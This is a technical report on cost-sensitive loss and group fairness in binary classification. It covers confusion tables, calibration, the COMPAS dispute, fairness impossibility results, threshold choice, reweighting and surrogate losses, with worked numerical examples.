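# Weighting False Positives and False Negatives: Cost-Sensitive Loss and Group Fairness in Binary Classification

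## Errors, base rates and group comparisons in binary classification

Binary classification sorts cases into two classes before the correct class is known. For example, a bank may predict which borrowers will default, and a court may use a risk tool to predict which defendants will reoffend. A false positive is a prediction that someone will have the outcome when they would not have had it. A false negative is a failure to predict the outcome for someone who will have it. One kind of error may be worse than the other, and either may affect some groups more than others. This unequal burden on groups set off the modern debate about fairness in classification.

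### The two-by-two table

A positive is a case that has the outcome being predicted, even if that outcome is bad. In criminal justice, a positive is a person who will reoffend. Flagging someone means predicting that they are a positive. A confusion table, or confusion matrix, sorts cases into four cells by actual outcome and prediction. The one below describes 1,000 invented people, 700 of whom a classifier has flagged.

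| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 500 true positives | 100 false negatives | 600 |
| Negative | 200 false positives | 200 true negatives | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who are positive, here 60%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives whom the classifier wrongly flags, 200 out of 400, or 50%. The false negative rate is the share of positives whom it fails to flag, 100 out of 600, or about 17%. The classifier makes twice as many false positives as false negatives, but its false positive rate is three times its false negative rate, because there are fewer negatives than positives.

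Both error rates are calculated along the rows, within groups that share an actual outcome, while predictive values are calculated down the columns, within groups that share a prediction. The positive predictive value (predictive value for short) is the share of flagged people who are positive, 500 out of 700, or 71%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are negative, 200 out of 300, or 67%. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call the column errors "conditional use error" because anyone using a forecast has only the forecast to go on. A judge looking at a flag wants to know the predictive value, but a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

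### Scores, thresholds and an example population

Most classifiers give each person a score and then flag everyone whose score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer people, which can only reduce false positives and add false negatives.

A score is calibrated if it equals the frequency of the outcome among the people who receive it. For example, of 100 people with a score of 0.6, 60 turn out positive. Calibration within groups means that this holds in each group separately. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) points out that calibration is a property of the whole set of people with a given score and can't be used to tell what a particular member of the set will do. It also notes that ordinary machine learning tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated within groups without special effort,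 provided group membership can be determined from the data.

The examples below all use a population of two groups, A and B, with 1,000 people each. Each person has one of four scores, and the scores are calibrated within each group.

| Score | A: people | A: positives | A: negatives | B: people | B: positives | B: negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 400 | 80 | 320 |
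| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

The base rate is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. A score of 0.6 means the same in both groups, which differ only in how many people have each score. The confusion table above is for group A at a threshold of 0.5.

### Criteria for comparing groups

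Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of whether a classifier treats groups alike. Six matter here:

- Equal positive prediction rates: the classifier flags the same share of every group. Other names are statistical parity and demographic parity.
- Equal false positive rates: the share of negatives flagged is the same in every group.
- Equal false negative rates: the share of positives left unflagged is the same in every group.
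- Equalized odds: both error rates are the same in every group.
- Equal predictive value, or predictive parity: the share of flagged people who are positive is the same in every group.
- Calibration within groups: every score equals the actual frequency of the outcome among the people who receive it, in each group.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the name "equalized odds" for predictions that are independent of group membership given the outcome. The paper cites as an advantage that a perfect classifier always meets this criterion. A perfect classifier would not produce equal positive prediction rates in the example population, because it would flag 60% of A and 40% of B. Berk and colleagues also object to requiring equal rates on practical grounds, because releasing men and women at the same rate might require a court to lock up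 women who pose no risk to public safety.

A score can be perfectly calibrated in both groups, as the score here is, and still have unequal predictive values. With the threshold at 0.5, 500 of the 700 people flagged in group A are positive (71%), against 200 of the 300 flagged in group B (67%). The rates differ because a larger share of A's flagged people score 0.8 rather than 0.6. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, makes the general point that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold when the groups' scores follow different distributions. The paper's definition of calibration is a little weaker than the one above. It requires only that people with the same score are positive equally often in both groups, so it also suits scores that are not probabilities, such as ranks from 1 to 10.

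### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk tool, made by the company Northpointe, that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. It gives these counts:

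| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its claim of racial bias on error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

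Northpointe, in its *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion after analysing the same data. Its main argument was predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk label was about equally good evidence of reoffending for either race. ProPublica's own table supports this fairly well, at 63% and 59%. Later accounts often describe the company's argument differently. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), for instance, write in *The Pokémon Theorem* that Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated. Chouldechova attributes the calibration argument to a separate group of critics, Flores and colleagues.

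Both sides were dividing the same false positives by different totals. ProPublica divided 805 and 349 by the number of people who did not reoffend. Dividing them by the number of people flagged gives 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants, which reverses the disparity. The two denominators are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with the number of people predicted positive as its denominator, which is the wrong one for ProPublica's finding.

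The exact percentages are less certain than the arithmetic that connects them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an error in ProPublica's two-year files, and arrests are an imperfect record of offences.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' criteria could not both have held in Broward County. The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for its predictive value, and FPR and FNR for its two error rates. Measured as shares of the whole group:

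- True positives are p × (1 − FNR), the positives that the classifier does not miss.
- For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of predictive value. False positives are therefore p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- Negatives are 1 − p. Dividing the false positives by the negatives gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any classifier that flags at least some positives, regardless of how it was built. For group A in the example, it gives 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.833 = 0.5, which is the group's false positive rate. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds that correspond to the base rate.

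In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which makes the odds 1.06 and 0.65. If COMPAS had had equal predictive value and equal false negative rates for both groups, the false positive rate of black defendants would still have been 1.63 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. The remaining difference reflects the lower false negative rate among black defendants, partly offset by their slightly higher predictive value. Chouldechova also found large gaps in both error rates when only scores above 7 counted as high risk, so moving the threshold would not have removed the problem.

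Conversely, a classifier with equal error rates across groups can make predictions that are right more often for one group than another. Berk and colleagues construct a classifier for people on parole that has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 40% for both men and women, so it satisfies equalized odds. Half the women and two thirds of the men fail on parole, so a prediction of failure is right 60% of the time for women and 75% of the time for men.

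Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores before any threshold is applied. They set three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for negatives in both groups, and the same average score for positives in both groups. The last two correspond to equal error rates for decisions. All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible.

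The example population shows the conflict. Negatives have an average score of 0.50 in group A and 0.33 in group B, while positives average 0.67 in A and 0.50 in B. On average, then, people in A who will not have the outcome get the same score as people in B who will.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a proof short enough to repeat. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate. If positives average m₁ and negatives average m₀, then p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p, which rearranges to

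(1 − p) × m₀ = p × (1 − m₁)

This is a straight line through the origin on a graph of 1 − m₁ against m₀, and its slope depends only on the base rate. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which cross only at the origin, where every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. Unless prediction is perfect, a designer who requires calibration can equalise one of the two averages across the groups, but not both.

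### When the conflict disappears

When two groups have equal base rates, a classifier can have the same predictive values and error rates in both, but its error rates can still differ if it has better information about one group. A perfect classifier has equal predictive values and error rates whatever the base rates. For decisions, a less demanding exception also exists. A classifier that makes no false positives has a positive predictive value of 100% in every group, even if it misses some positives, so the base rate drops out of Chouldechova's equation. This exception fails if the negative predictive value must match too, because at the same false negative rate, missed positives make up a larger share of the unflagged in the group with the higher base rate.

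Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet their three fairness conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

Calibration and equal error rates are easier to reconcile if calibration applies to the score and equal error rates apply only to the decisions made with it. The textbook chapter *Classification* states that its impossibility proof for binary classifiers does not cover this combination. A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the threshold for the second group to 0.30 raised its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the first group's. This approach requires a different threshold for each group. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), look for scores that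 avoid this requirement, so that a rational decision-maker who ignores group membership would still produce equal error rates. They accept that equal error rates will generally require departures from the most accurate classifications.

All these results take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption and let people choose their behaviour in response to how the classifier will treat them. An institution could then equalise the error rates and, after that, adjust the fines or rewards until both groups comply at the same rate, which also equalises predictive value. But two people with the same classification may then face different penalties because they belong to different groups.

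## The weighted loss and the decision threshold it implies

The comparison of groups A and B used a threshold of 0.5, but the scores alone can't settle whether a lower or higher one would have been better. The answer depends on how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. The weighted loss puts that judgement into one number, the error weight c, which lies between 0 and 1. Each false positive counts c and each false negative counts 1 − c:

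weighted loss = c × (number of false positives) + (1 − c) × (number of false negatives)

A lower weighted loss is better. At the 0.5 threshold, group A has 200 false positives and 100 false negatives, so with c = 0.3 its weighted loss is 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130. The cost ratio, c/(1 − c), is the number of false negatives that count as much as one false positive. With c = 0.3 it is 3/7, so seven false positives count as much as three false negatives. With c = 0.5, the two errors count equally.

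The weights add up to 1 only for convenience. Doubling both would double every classifier's loss and leave the ranking unchanged. Papers differ on which error gets the weight c. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) assigns it to false positives, as this report does. Others assign it to false negatives, and a reader who overlooks this will mistake a cautious rule for an aggressive one.

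### From four costs to one weight

Correct decisions can have costs too. Treating a patient who is ill still takes money and time. A full cost matrix therefore has four entries, one for each cell of the confusion table. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) showed that the best decision depends on only one number derived from these four.

Write C(FP) for the cost of a false positive, and likewise for the other three cells. For a person who is positive with probability p, the expected costs are:

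- if flagged, (1 − p) × C(FP) + p × C(TP)
- if not flagged, (1 − p) × C(TN) + p × C(FN)

Collecting the terms for negatives on one side and those for positives on the other, flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × [C(FP) − C(TN)] < p × [C(FN) − C(TP)]

Only two differences remain: the extra cost of wrongly flagging a negative and the extra cost of missing a positive. Dividing each by their sum turns them into c and 1 − c:

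c = [C(FP) − C(TN)] / [C(FP) − C(TN) + C(FN) − C(TP)]

Elkan requires both differences to be positive, so that an error always costs more than the correct decision. If flagging a negative cost no more than leaving it unflagged, the best policy would be to flag everyone without using a classifier.

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe the same step as subtracting one constant from both costs that apply to negatives and another from both costs that apply to positives. The subtraction doesn't change which decision has the lower expected cost, because a person's actual outcome is the same under either decision and both costs therefore change by the same amount.

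Elkan's example of a badly built cost matrix comes from a well-known data set of German loan applicants. The matrix sets a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, 5 for lending to one who defaults, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan calls this incoherent because a refused loan leaves the bank in the same position whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Measured from the bank's position before the decision, a refusal costs 0 in both cases, a loan to a defaulter costs 5, and a loan to a customer who repays costs −1, a profit. The bank then loses 4 on a group with one customer for each of these four outcomes and earns 4 on a group of four customers who all repay their loans, a difference of 8. Under the published matrix, the two groups cost 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

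The flaw does not affect the decision, however. Taking default as the positive outcome, the extra costs are 1 and 5 under both matrices, so c = 1/6 for both. The matrices give different results only because Elkan's two scenarios contain different numbers of defaulters. The subtracted constants add up to the same total for every classifier applied to the same people, so they don't change the ranking. That total differs between populations with different base rates, so the weighted loss is safe for comparing two classifiers on one population but not for comparing the total harm done in two populations.

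The reduction also rests on assumptions about the costs themselves:

- Costs add up. The hundredth false positive costs as much as the first, which would be untrue of a clinic with room for only fifty follow-up appointments.
- Everyone who suffers the same error bears the same cost. Ling and Sheng state this assumption in a footnote.
- The decision doesn't change the outcome. If detention made a person more likely to reoffend later, or if people changed their behaviour in response to the classifier, as in Penn and Patty's model, the subtraction would no longer be harmless.

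### The best threshold equals the error weight

After the reduction, correct decisions cost nothing. Take a person with a calibrated score of p. If the classifier flags them, they turn out to be negative with probability 1 − p, and the error costs c. If it doesn't, they turn out to be positive with probability p, and the error costs 1 − c. The expected costs are therefore c(1 − p) for flagging and (1 − c)p for not flagging. Flagging is better when

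c(1 − p) < (1 − c)p

c − cp < p − cp

c < p

The best rule is to flag everyone whose score is above c. At p = c, both decisions have the same expected loss. The total loss is the sum of individual losses, so choosing the decision with the lower expected loss for each person also minimizes the expected total.

Groups A and B together contain 2,000 people, half of them positive, with 500 people at each score. With c = 0.3, flagging a person who scores 0.4 has an expected weighted loss of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and not flagging them has an expected weighted loss of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The classifier should therefore flag them, even though they are more likely negative than positive. For a person who scores 0.2, the expected loss is 0.24 with flagging and 0.14 without, so the classifier should not flag them. The next table gives the weighted loss of every threshold rule for three values of c.

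| Scores flagged | False positives | False negatives | Loss, c = 0.3 | Loss, c = 0.5 | Loss, c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| 0.4 and above | 600 | 100 | **250** | 350 | 450 |
| 0.6 and above | 300 | 300 | 300 | **300** | 300 |
| 0.8 only | 100 | 600 | 450 | 350 | **250** |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 300 |

In each column, the rule that flags scores above c has the lowest loss. Choosing the wrong threshold can raise the loss considerably. With c = 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 does no better than flagging all 2,000 people, and with c = 0.7 it does no better than flagging nobody. Small changes in c often don't change who is flagged. Any value between 0.2 and 0.4 leads to the same 1,500 flags, because nobody's score falls in that range.

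The base rate doesn't appear in the rule, so a threshold of 0.3 is right for c = 0.3 whether 2% or 60% of people are positive, provided the score is calibrated in the population where the classifier is used. Elkan gives the example of a large card payment, which a bank may reasonably refuse even when it is probably legitimate.

### Weights on counts and weights on rates

Many researchers weight error rates instead of error counts. The balanced error, for example, is the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate, so the two rates get equal weight. An error in the smaller class still raises the balanced error more than an error in the larger class, because each rate is the number of errors in a class divided by the size of that class.

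Suppose 2% of 10,000 people are positive, so there are 200 positives and 9,800 negatives. One more false negative raises the false negative rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. It takes 49 more false positives to raise the false positive rate by as much. Anyone who weights the two rates equally therefore treats one false negative as being as bad as 49 false positives.

The general conversion follows from a formula in Menon and Williamson. Write π for the base rate. Divided by the number of people, the weighted loss is

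π(1 − c) × (false negative rate) + (1 − π)c × (false positive rate)

If r is the weight on the false positive rate and 1 − r the weight on the false negative rate, then

r/(1 − r) = c/(1 − c) × (1 − π)/π

Setting r = 1/2 gives c = π, which Columbia University's *Machine learning lecture slides* (2020) also derive. Minimising the balanced error thus means flagging everyone whose risk is above average. In the population with a 2% base rate, that includes people with a 3% risk, 97% of whom are negative.

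Weights on counts and weights on rates coincide in the pooled example because the base rate is 50%, but they differ within the groups. Minimising the balanced error separately in each group would mean c = 0.6 in group A and c = 0.4 in group B, so a wrongly flagged person would count for more in A than in B.

A large weight on the rare class can be chosen for two different reasons. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained models to read chest X-rays with a weight of 99 to 1 in favour of pneumonia. They note that such a ratio could reflect a belief that missing pneumonia is far worse than a false alarm, or a correction for rarity in data where about 1% of images show the disease. Ling and Sheng mention the practice of setting costs from the class frequencies when the true costs are unknown. This amounts to weighting the false positive and false negative rates equally.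 As a disease became more common, each missed case would therefore count for less relative to a false alarm, even though missing it would do the patient the same harm.

### The same choice on the ROC curve

An ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") shows what each threshold achieves. It plots the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the false negative rate, against the false positive rate. For the pooled population it connects five points:

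| Scores flagged | False positive rate | True positive rate | Slope of the segment leading to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – |
| 0.8 only | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 0.6 and above | 30% | 70% | 1.5 |
| 0.4 and above | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |

Points with the same weighted loss lie on a straight line. By the formula for the loss per person, raising the false positive rate by one point adds c(1 − π) to the loss, and raising the true positive rate by one point removes (1 − c)π. To keep the loss constant, the true positive rate has to rise by

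c(1 − π) / ((1 − c)π)

for every point of false positive rate, and this is the slope of the line. Lines further up and to the left have a lower loss. The best threshold is at the point where the curve touches the lowest-loss line that it can reach. If the curve is smooth, its own slope there equals the slope of the line.

The pooled population has π = 0.5, so the slope equals the cost ratio: 0.43 for c = 0.3, 1 for c = 0.5 and 2.33 for c = 0.7. Starting from the bottom left, moving along the curve lowers the loss as long as the next segment is steeper than the line. With c = 0.5, we take the segments with slopes 4 and 1.5 and stop before the one with slope 0.67. This gives a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 70%, which matches the result from the table of losses.

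The two methods must give the same threshold. Each segment of the curve represents the people with one score, and for a calibrated score p its slope is p/(1 − p) × (1 − π)/π. When we require this slope to exceed the slope of the line, the base-rate factor (1 − π)/π cancels from both sides, leaving p/(1 − p) > c/(1 − c), which is equivalent to p > c.

The best point on an ROC curve depends heavily on whether the loss weights error counts or error rates. The balanced error always corresponds to a slope of 1. At a 2% base rate, weighting false positives and false negatives equally by count corresponds to a slope of 49. Only the very start of a curve can be that steep, so the best classifier under this loss flags few people or nobody.

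### Moving the threshold or reweighting the data

A designer who has chosen c can apply it after or during training. The first method, moving the threshold, trains a model without weights to estimate each person's probability p, then flags everyone whose p is above c. The second, reweighting, gives each negative example in the training data a weight of c and each positive example a weight of 1 − c, then flags everyone whose score is above 0.5. Deleting or duplicating examples in the same proportions serves the same purpose as reweighting.

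Elkan proved the general formula for reweighting. To make a learning method that normally uses a threshold of t behave as if it used c, multiply the number of negatives by

c/(1 − c) × (1 − t)/t

For the usual t = 0.5, the factor is the cost ratio, so with c = 0.3 the 1,000 negatives in the pooled population would count as 429.

The two methods agree if the model learns the probabilities exactly. Among people with a true frequency of p, positives make up this share of the reweighted data:

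p′ = (1 − c)p / [(1 − c)p + c(1 − p)]

This share is above one half exactly when (1 − c)p is greater than c(1 − p), which is the condition for flagging that produced the threshold c. In the pooled population the scores become:

| True frequency | Score after reweighting, c = 0.3 | Score after reweighting, c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

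With c = 0.3, three of the four scores are above 0.5, and with c = 0.7, only the top one is, so the flags are the same as before.

The scores are no longer calibrated. Of the people who score 0.61 in the middle column, only 40% are positive. Reweighting has multiplied everyone's odds by (1 − c)/c, which is 7/3 here. By another of Elkan's theorems, correct probabilities would change in the same way if the base rate were higher but the positives and negatives were otherwise unchanged. Anyone who knows c can undo the distortion by multiplying the odds by c/(1 − c). For example, a score of 0.61 has odds of about 1.56, which become 0.67, or a probability of 0.4.

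If someone trains with c = 0.3 and then also lowers the threshold to 0.3, without first undoing the weighting's effect on the scores, they count the costs twice. Every score in the middle column is above 0.3, so they would flag all 2,000 people and raise the loss from 250 to 300.

Resampling can add errors of its own because it changes how much data the model learns from. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of classifiers that combine many decision trees, found that SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rare class, worsened calibration only slightly. Randomly deleting examples of the common class did much more damage, and the damage grew steeply as the classes became more unequal. When the common class was 70 times as large as the rare one, the main problem was that too few examples remained to learn from.

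### When the two methods give different classifiers

Real models don't learn probabilities exactly, so the choice between reweighting and moving the threshold matters. Elkan recommended moving the threshold because, he argued, reweighting has little effect on the standard methods of the time. A Bayesian classifier models positives and negatives separately, so changing their proportions changes only its estimate of the base rate. Growing a decision tree is also fairly insensitive to the proportions, but pruning, which cuts back branches that seem unhelpful, is very sensitive to them. When one class is rare, pruning can reduce the tree to a single node that assigns everyone to the common class. Elkan therefore recommended leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its probability estimates.

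The case for reweighting is stronger when the model is too simple for the data. A linear classifier separates positives from negatives with a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two features). Moving its threshold shifts the line without turning it. If the true boundary is curved, the line that fits best where p is near 0.3 may run in a different direction from the one that fits best where p is near 0.5. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, give a simulated example with two features. The best line for their target measure wasn't parallel to the one an ordinary linear classifier had learned, so shifting the threshold could not have produced it.

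Their target was the F0.5 measure, which combines predictive value with the true positive rate and gives more importance to predictive value. The example is relevant to the weighted loss because they also prove that optimising a measure of this kind is equivalent to minimising a loss with fixed costs for each cell of the confusion table. The costs depend on F, the best value that the measure can reach. Their formula gives c = 0.8F for F0.5 and c = F/2 for the more common F1 measure, which treats predictive value and the true positive rate alike.

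*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) measured how much threshold tuning improved F1 in 540 comparisons across 45 tasks, and found practically no correlation between the improvement and calibration error. Neural networks had by far the largest calibration error and the smallest average gain. Even a perfectly calibrated model can gain from tuning, because the best threshold for F1 is F/2, where F is the highest achievable F1, and this is below 0.5 unless prediction is perfect. These results are a good reason not to use calibration error to decide whether to tune for F1. They don't show that someone with a fixed c can ignore calibration, since a threshold of c is only right for calibrated scores.

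When calibration is in doubt, it is sensible to search for the best threshold on held-out data. Ling and Sheng point out that this search only requires the model to rank people correctly. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, includes an example of a tool that does the search with constant costs.

Very flexible models cause the opposite problem for reweighting. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a deep neural network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate the positives from the negatives in its training data. A network that classifies every training example correctly has almost no loss left for the weights to scale. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside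 the network. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfying because the designer must adjust a regularisation setting to express a judgement about costs.

Later work found that this fading depends on the loss function and on whether the data are separable. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces it to loss functions that shrink exponentially as the model grows more confident. Training with such a loss leads to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, whatever the weights. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights still affect the final boundary. The paper proves this for linear classifiers and confirms it experimentally for neural networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduces the fading on separable data. On data that a linear model could not separate, the weights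 still had an effect, and the model assigned more test examples to the class with the higher weight.

Autor and colleagues go further and find that reweighting can make a model worse by the standard that the weights express. They trained image classifiers with a 99-to-1 weight on one class and compared them with classifiers trained without weights and adjusted afterwards with the formula for p′. They averaged five training runs for each method and scored both on a weighted logistic loss, which evaluates the probabilities as well as the decisions.

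| Class with the higher weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung (X-ray) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats (photographs) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (photographs) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

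They attribute this to extreme weights pushing the scores close together. With a weight of 99 to 1, a person with a 10% risk should score 0.92 and one with a 50% risk should score 0.99. Because these scores are so close, training does little to improve the model's ability to tell the two people apart.

The gains in the decisions were smaller. Weighted classification performance rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and didn't change for enlarged heart or infiltration. The experiments also used very unequal weights and more than two classes. Autor and colleagues describe earlier results for two classes as broadly consistent with theirs, but find weighted training clearly worse only with several classes. The adjustment after training is essential in any case, because without it, weighted training did much better than unweighted training.

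Together, these results favour learning the probabilities without weights and moving the threshold, at least when the model is flexible enough to estimate them well. This also avoids retraining when c changes. Reweighting remains useful for simple models and for methods that don't produce probabilities.

### Surrogate losses and Fisher consistency

Training can't usually minimise the weighted loss directly. The loss jumps when a person crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in the model typically gives no hint of which direction to go. Designers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smoother loss that is easier to work with. Let h be the model's raw output, with the classifier flagging people for whom h is above 0. The weighted logistic loss is

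- (1 − c) × log(1 + e^(−h)) for a positive
- c × log(1 + e^h) for a negative

A surrogate is useful only if minimising it leads to the right decisions. Formally, it must be Fisher consistent, which means that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the h that minimises it is positive for everyone with p > c and negative for everyone with p < c.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, restate a simple test for this. Suppose the surrogate is convex, and let L₊ and L₋ be its parts for positives and negatives. The slope of L₊ at h = 0 must be negative, the slope of L₋ must be positive, and

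c × (slope of L₊ at 0) + (1 − c) × (slope of L₋ at 0) = 0

The left-hand side is the slope of the expected surrogate loss at output 0 for a person with p = c. If this slope is zero, the best output for that person is 0, so the output changes sign at p = c. For the weighted logistic loss, the two slopes are −(1 − c)/2 and c/2, and the left-hand side is zero for every c. Without weights, the slopes are −1/2 and 1/2, and the condition holds only for c = 0.5.

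A model trained with the unweighted logistic loss can be used for any c, because p can be recovered from its output and the designer can move the threshold after training. The Columbia slides show that the ideal output under the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, depends only on whether p is above or below one half. Since p can't be recovered from that output, a designer who uses the hinge loss has to choose c before training.

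Fisher consistency describes what happens at the exact minimum of the surrogate loss, which no training run reaches. Mao and colleagues show that if the model class is unrestricted and a weighted surrogate is within t of its minimum, the weighted loss per person is within t of its own minimum for the hinge loss and within 2√(Mt) for the logistic loss, where M is the larger of the two error weights. With c = 0.3 and t = 0.01, these bounds are 0.01 and about 0.17. The logistic bound is weak because it is larger than the entire loss of the best rule in the pooled population, which is 250/2,000 = 0.125 per person. Both are worst-case bounds, so they don't mean that logistic models usually perform worse.

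Mao and colleagues' main contribution is a set of bounds for restricted models, such as linear ones, to which Fisher consistency doesn't apply. The bounds compare a model with the best one in its class and include a correction for how well that class can minimise the surrogate. The correction is zero when the class contains an ideal model. When it is large, a model may minimise the surrogate within its class and still make decisions some way from the best the class allows.

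Adding a fairness requirement further complicates the training objective. Song and colleagues study objectives that combine a surrogate for errors with one for the difference between groups. They show that consistency depends on how the two surrogates interact as well as on the choice of each. They give conditions on the surrogates' slopes at zero that a designer can check for any pair, and confirm that logistic, hinge and exponential versions can meet them.

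### Costs that vary between individuals

The same error often costs more in one case than in another. Elkan illustrates this with card payments of different sizes. Refusing a fraudulent payment of x dollars brings a benefit of $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and approving it loses the full x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and approving it earns 2% of x. Wrongly refusing therefore costs 20 + 0.02x more than the correct decision, and wrongly approving costs 20 + x more. The reduction to one parameter still works, but it has to be repeated for each payment:

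| Payment | Extra cost of wrongly refusing | Extra cost of wrongly approving | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20.20 | $30 | 0.40 |
| $100 | $22 | $120 | 0.15 |
| $1,000 | $40 | $1,020 | 0.04 |

The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above 4%, but a $10 payment only if it is above 40%, so a single threshold would not work for both.

Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, develop this into a general method. The decision-maker specifies the cost of each of the four outcomes as a function of a person's characteristics x. The error weight becomes a function too:

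c(x) = (extra cost of a false positive) / (extra cost of a false positive + extra cost of a false negative)

with both costs evaluated at x. The best rule flags a person when their probability is above c(x). For a lender, the extra cost of refusing a good borrower is the lost profit, and the extra cost of accepting a defaulter is the lost money. If a loan would earn $100 or lose $900, c(x) is 0.1, and if another would earn $200 or lose $600, it is 0.25.

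Reweighting extends to this case by giving each training example a weight proportional to the extra cost of misclassifying it. A fraudulent $1,000 payment would get a weight of 1,020 and a legitimate one a weight of 40. Babii and colleagues prove that the ideal solution of the weighted problem then flags exactly the cases whose probability is above c(x), for a family of surrogates that includes the logistic and exponential losses. Their bounds for practical training cover logistic regression, boosting, support vector machines and deep networks. In their network design, c(x) is an input to the final layer, so the network doesn't have to learn the cost function from the data.

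The proofs assume that every error costs at least some fixed amount more than the correct decision, and that all costs are limited. The bounds on how fast the classifier improves with more data depend on how many people have a probability close to their own threshold. If few do, the classifier approaches the best rule quickly.

Babii and colleagues used the method to predict violent reoffending within two years, with 11,181 records from ProPublica's Broward County data. They drew on an existing cost-benefit analysis of pretrial detention and let the costs depend on the alleged crime, the length of detention and other characteristics. The framework also allows costs to depend on race, which would give different groups different thresholds.

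## Equal weights as a benchmark, and what other weights change

When c = 1/2, each error adds one half to the loss, so the weighted loss is half the number of errors. The classifier with the lowest loss therefore has the highest accuracy, which is the share of people classified correctly. For a calibrated score, the best threshold is 0.5, which flags everyone who is more likely positive than negative.

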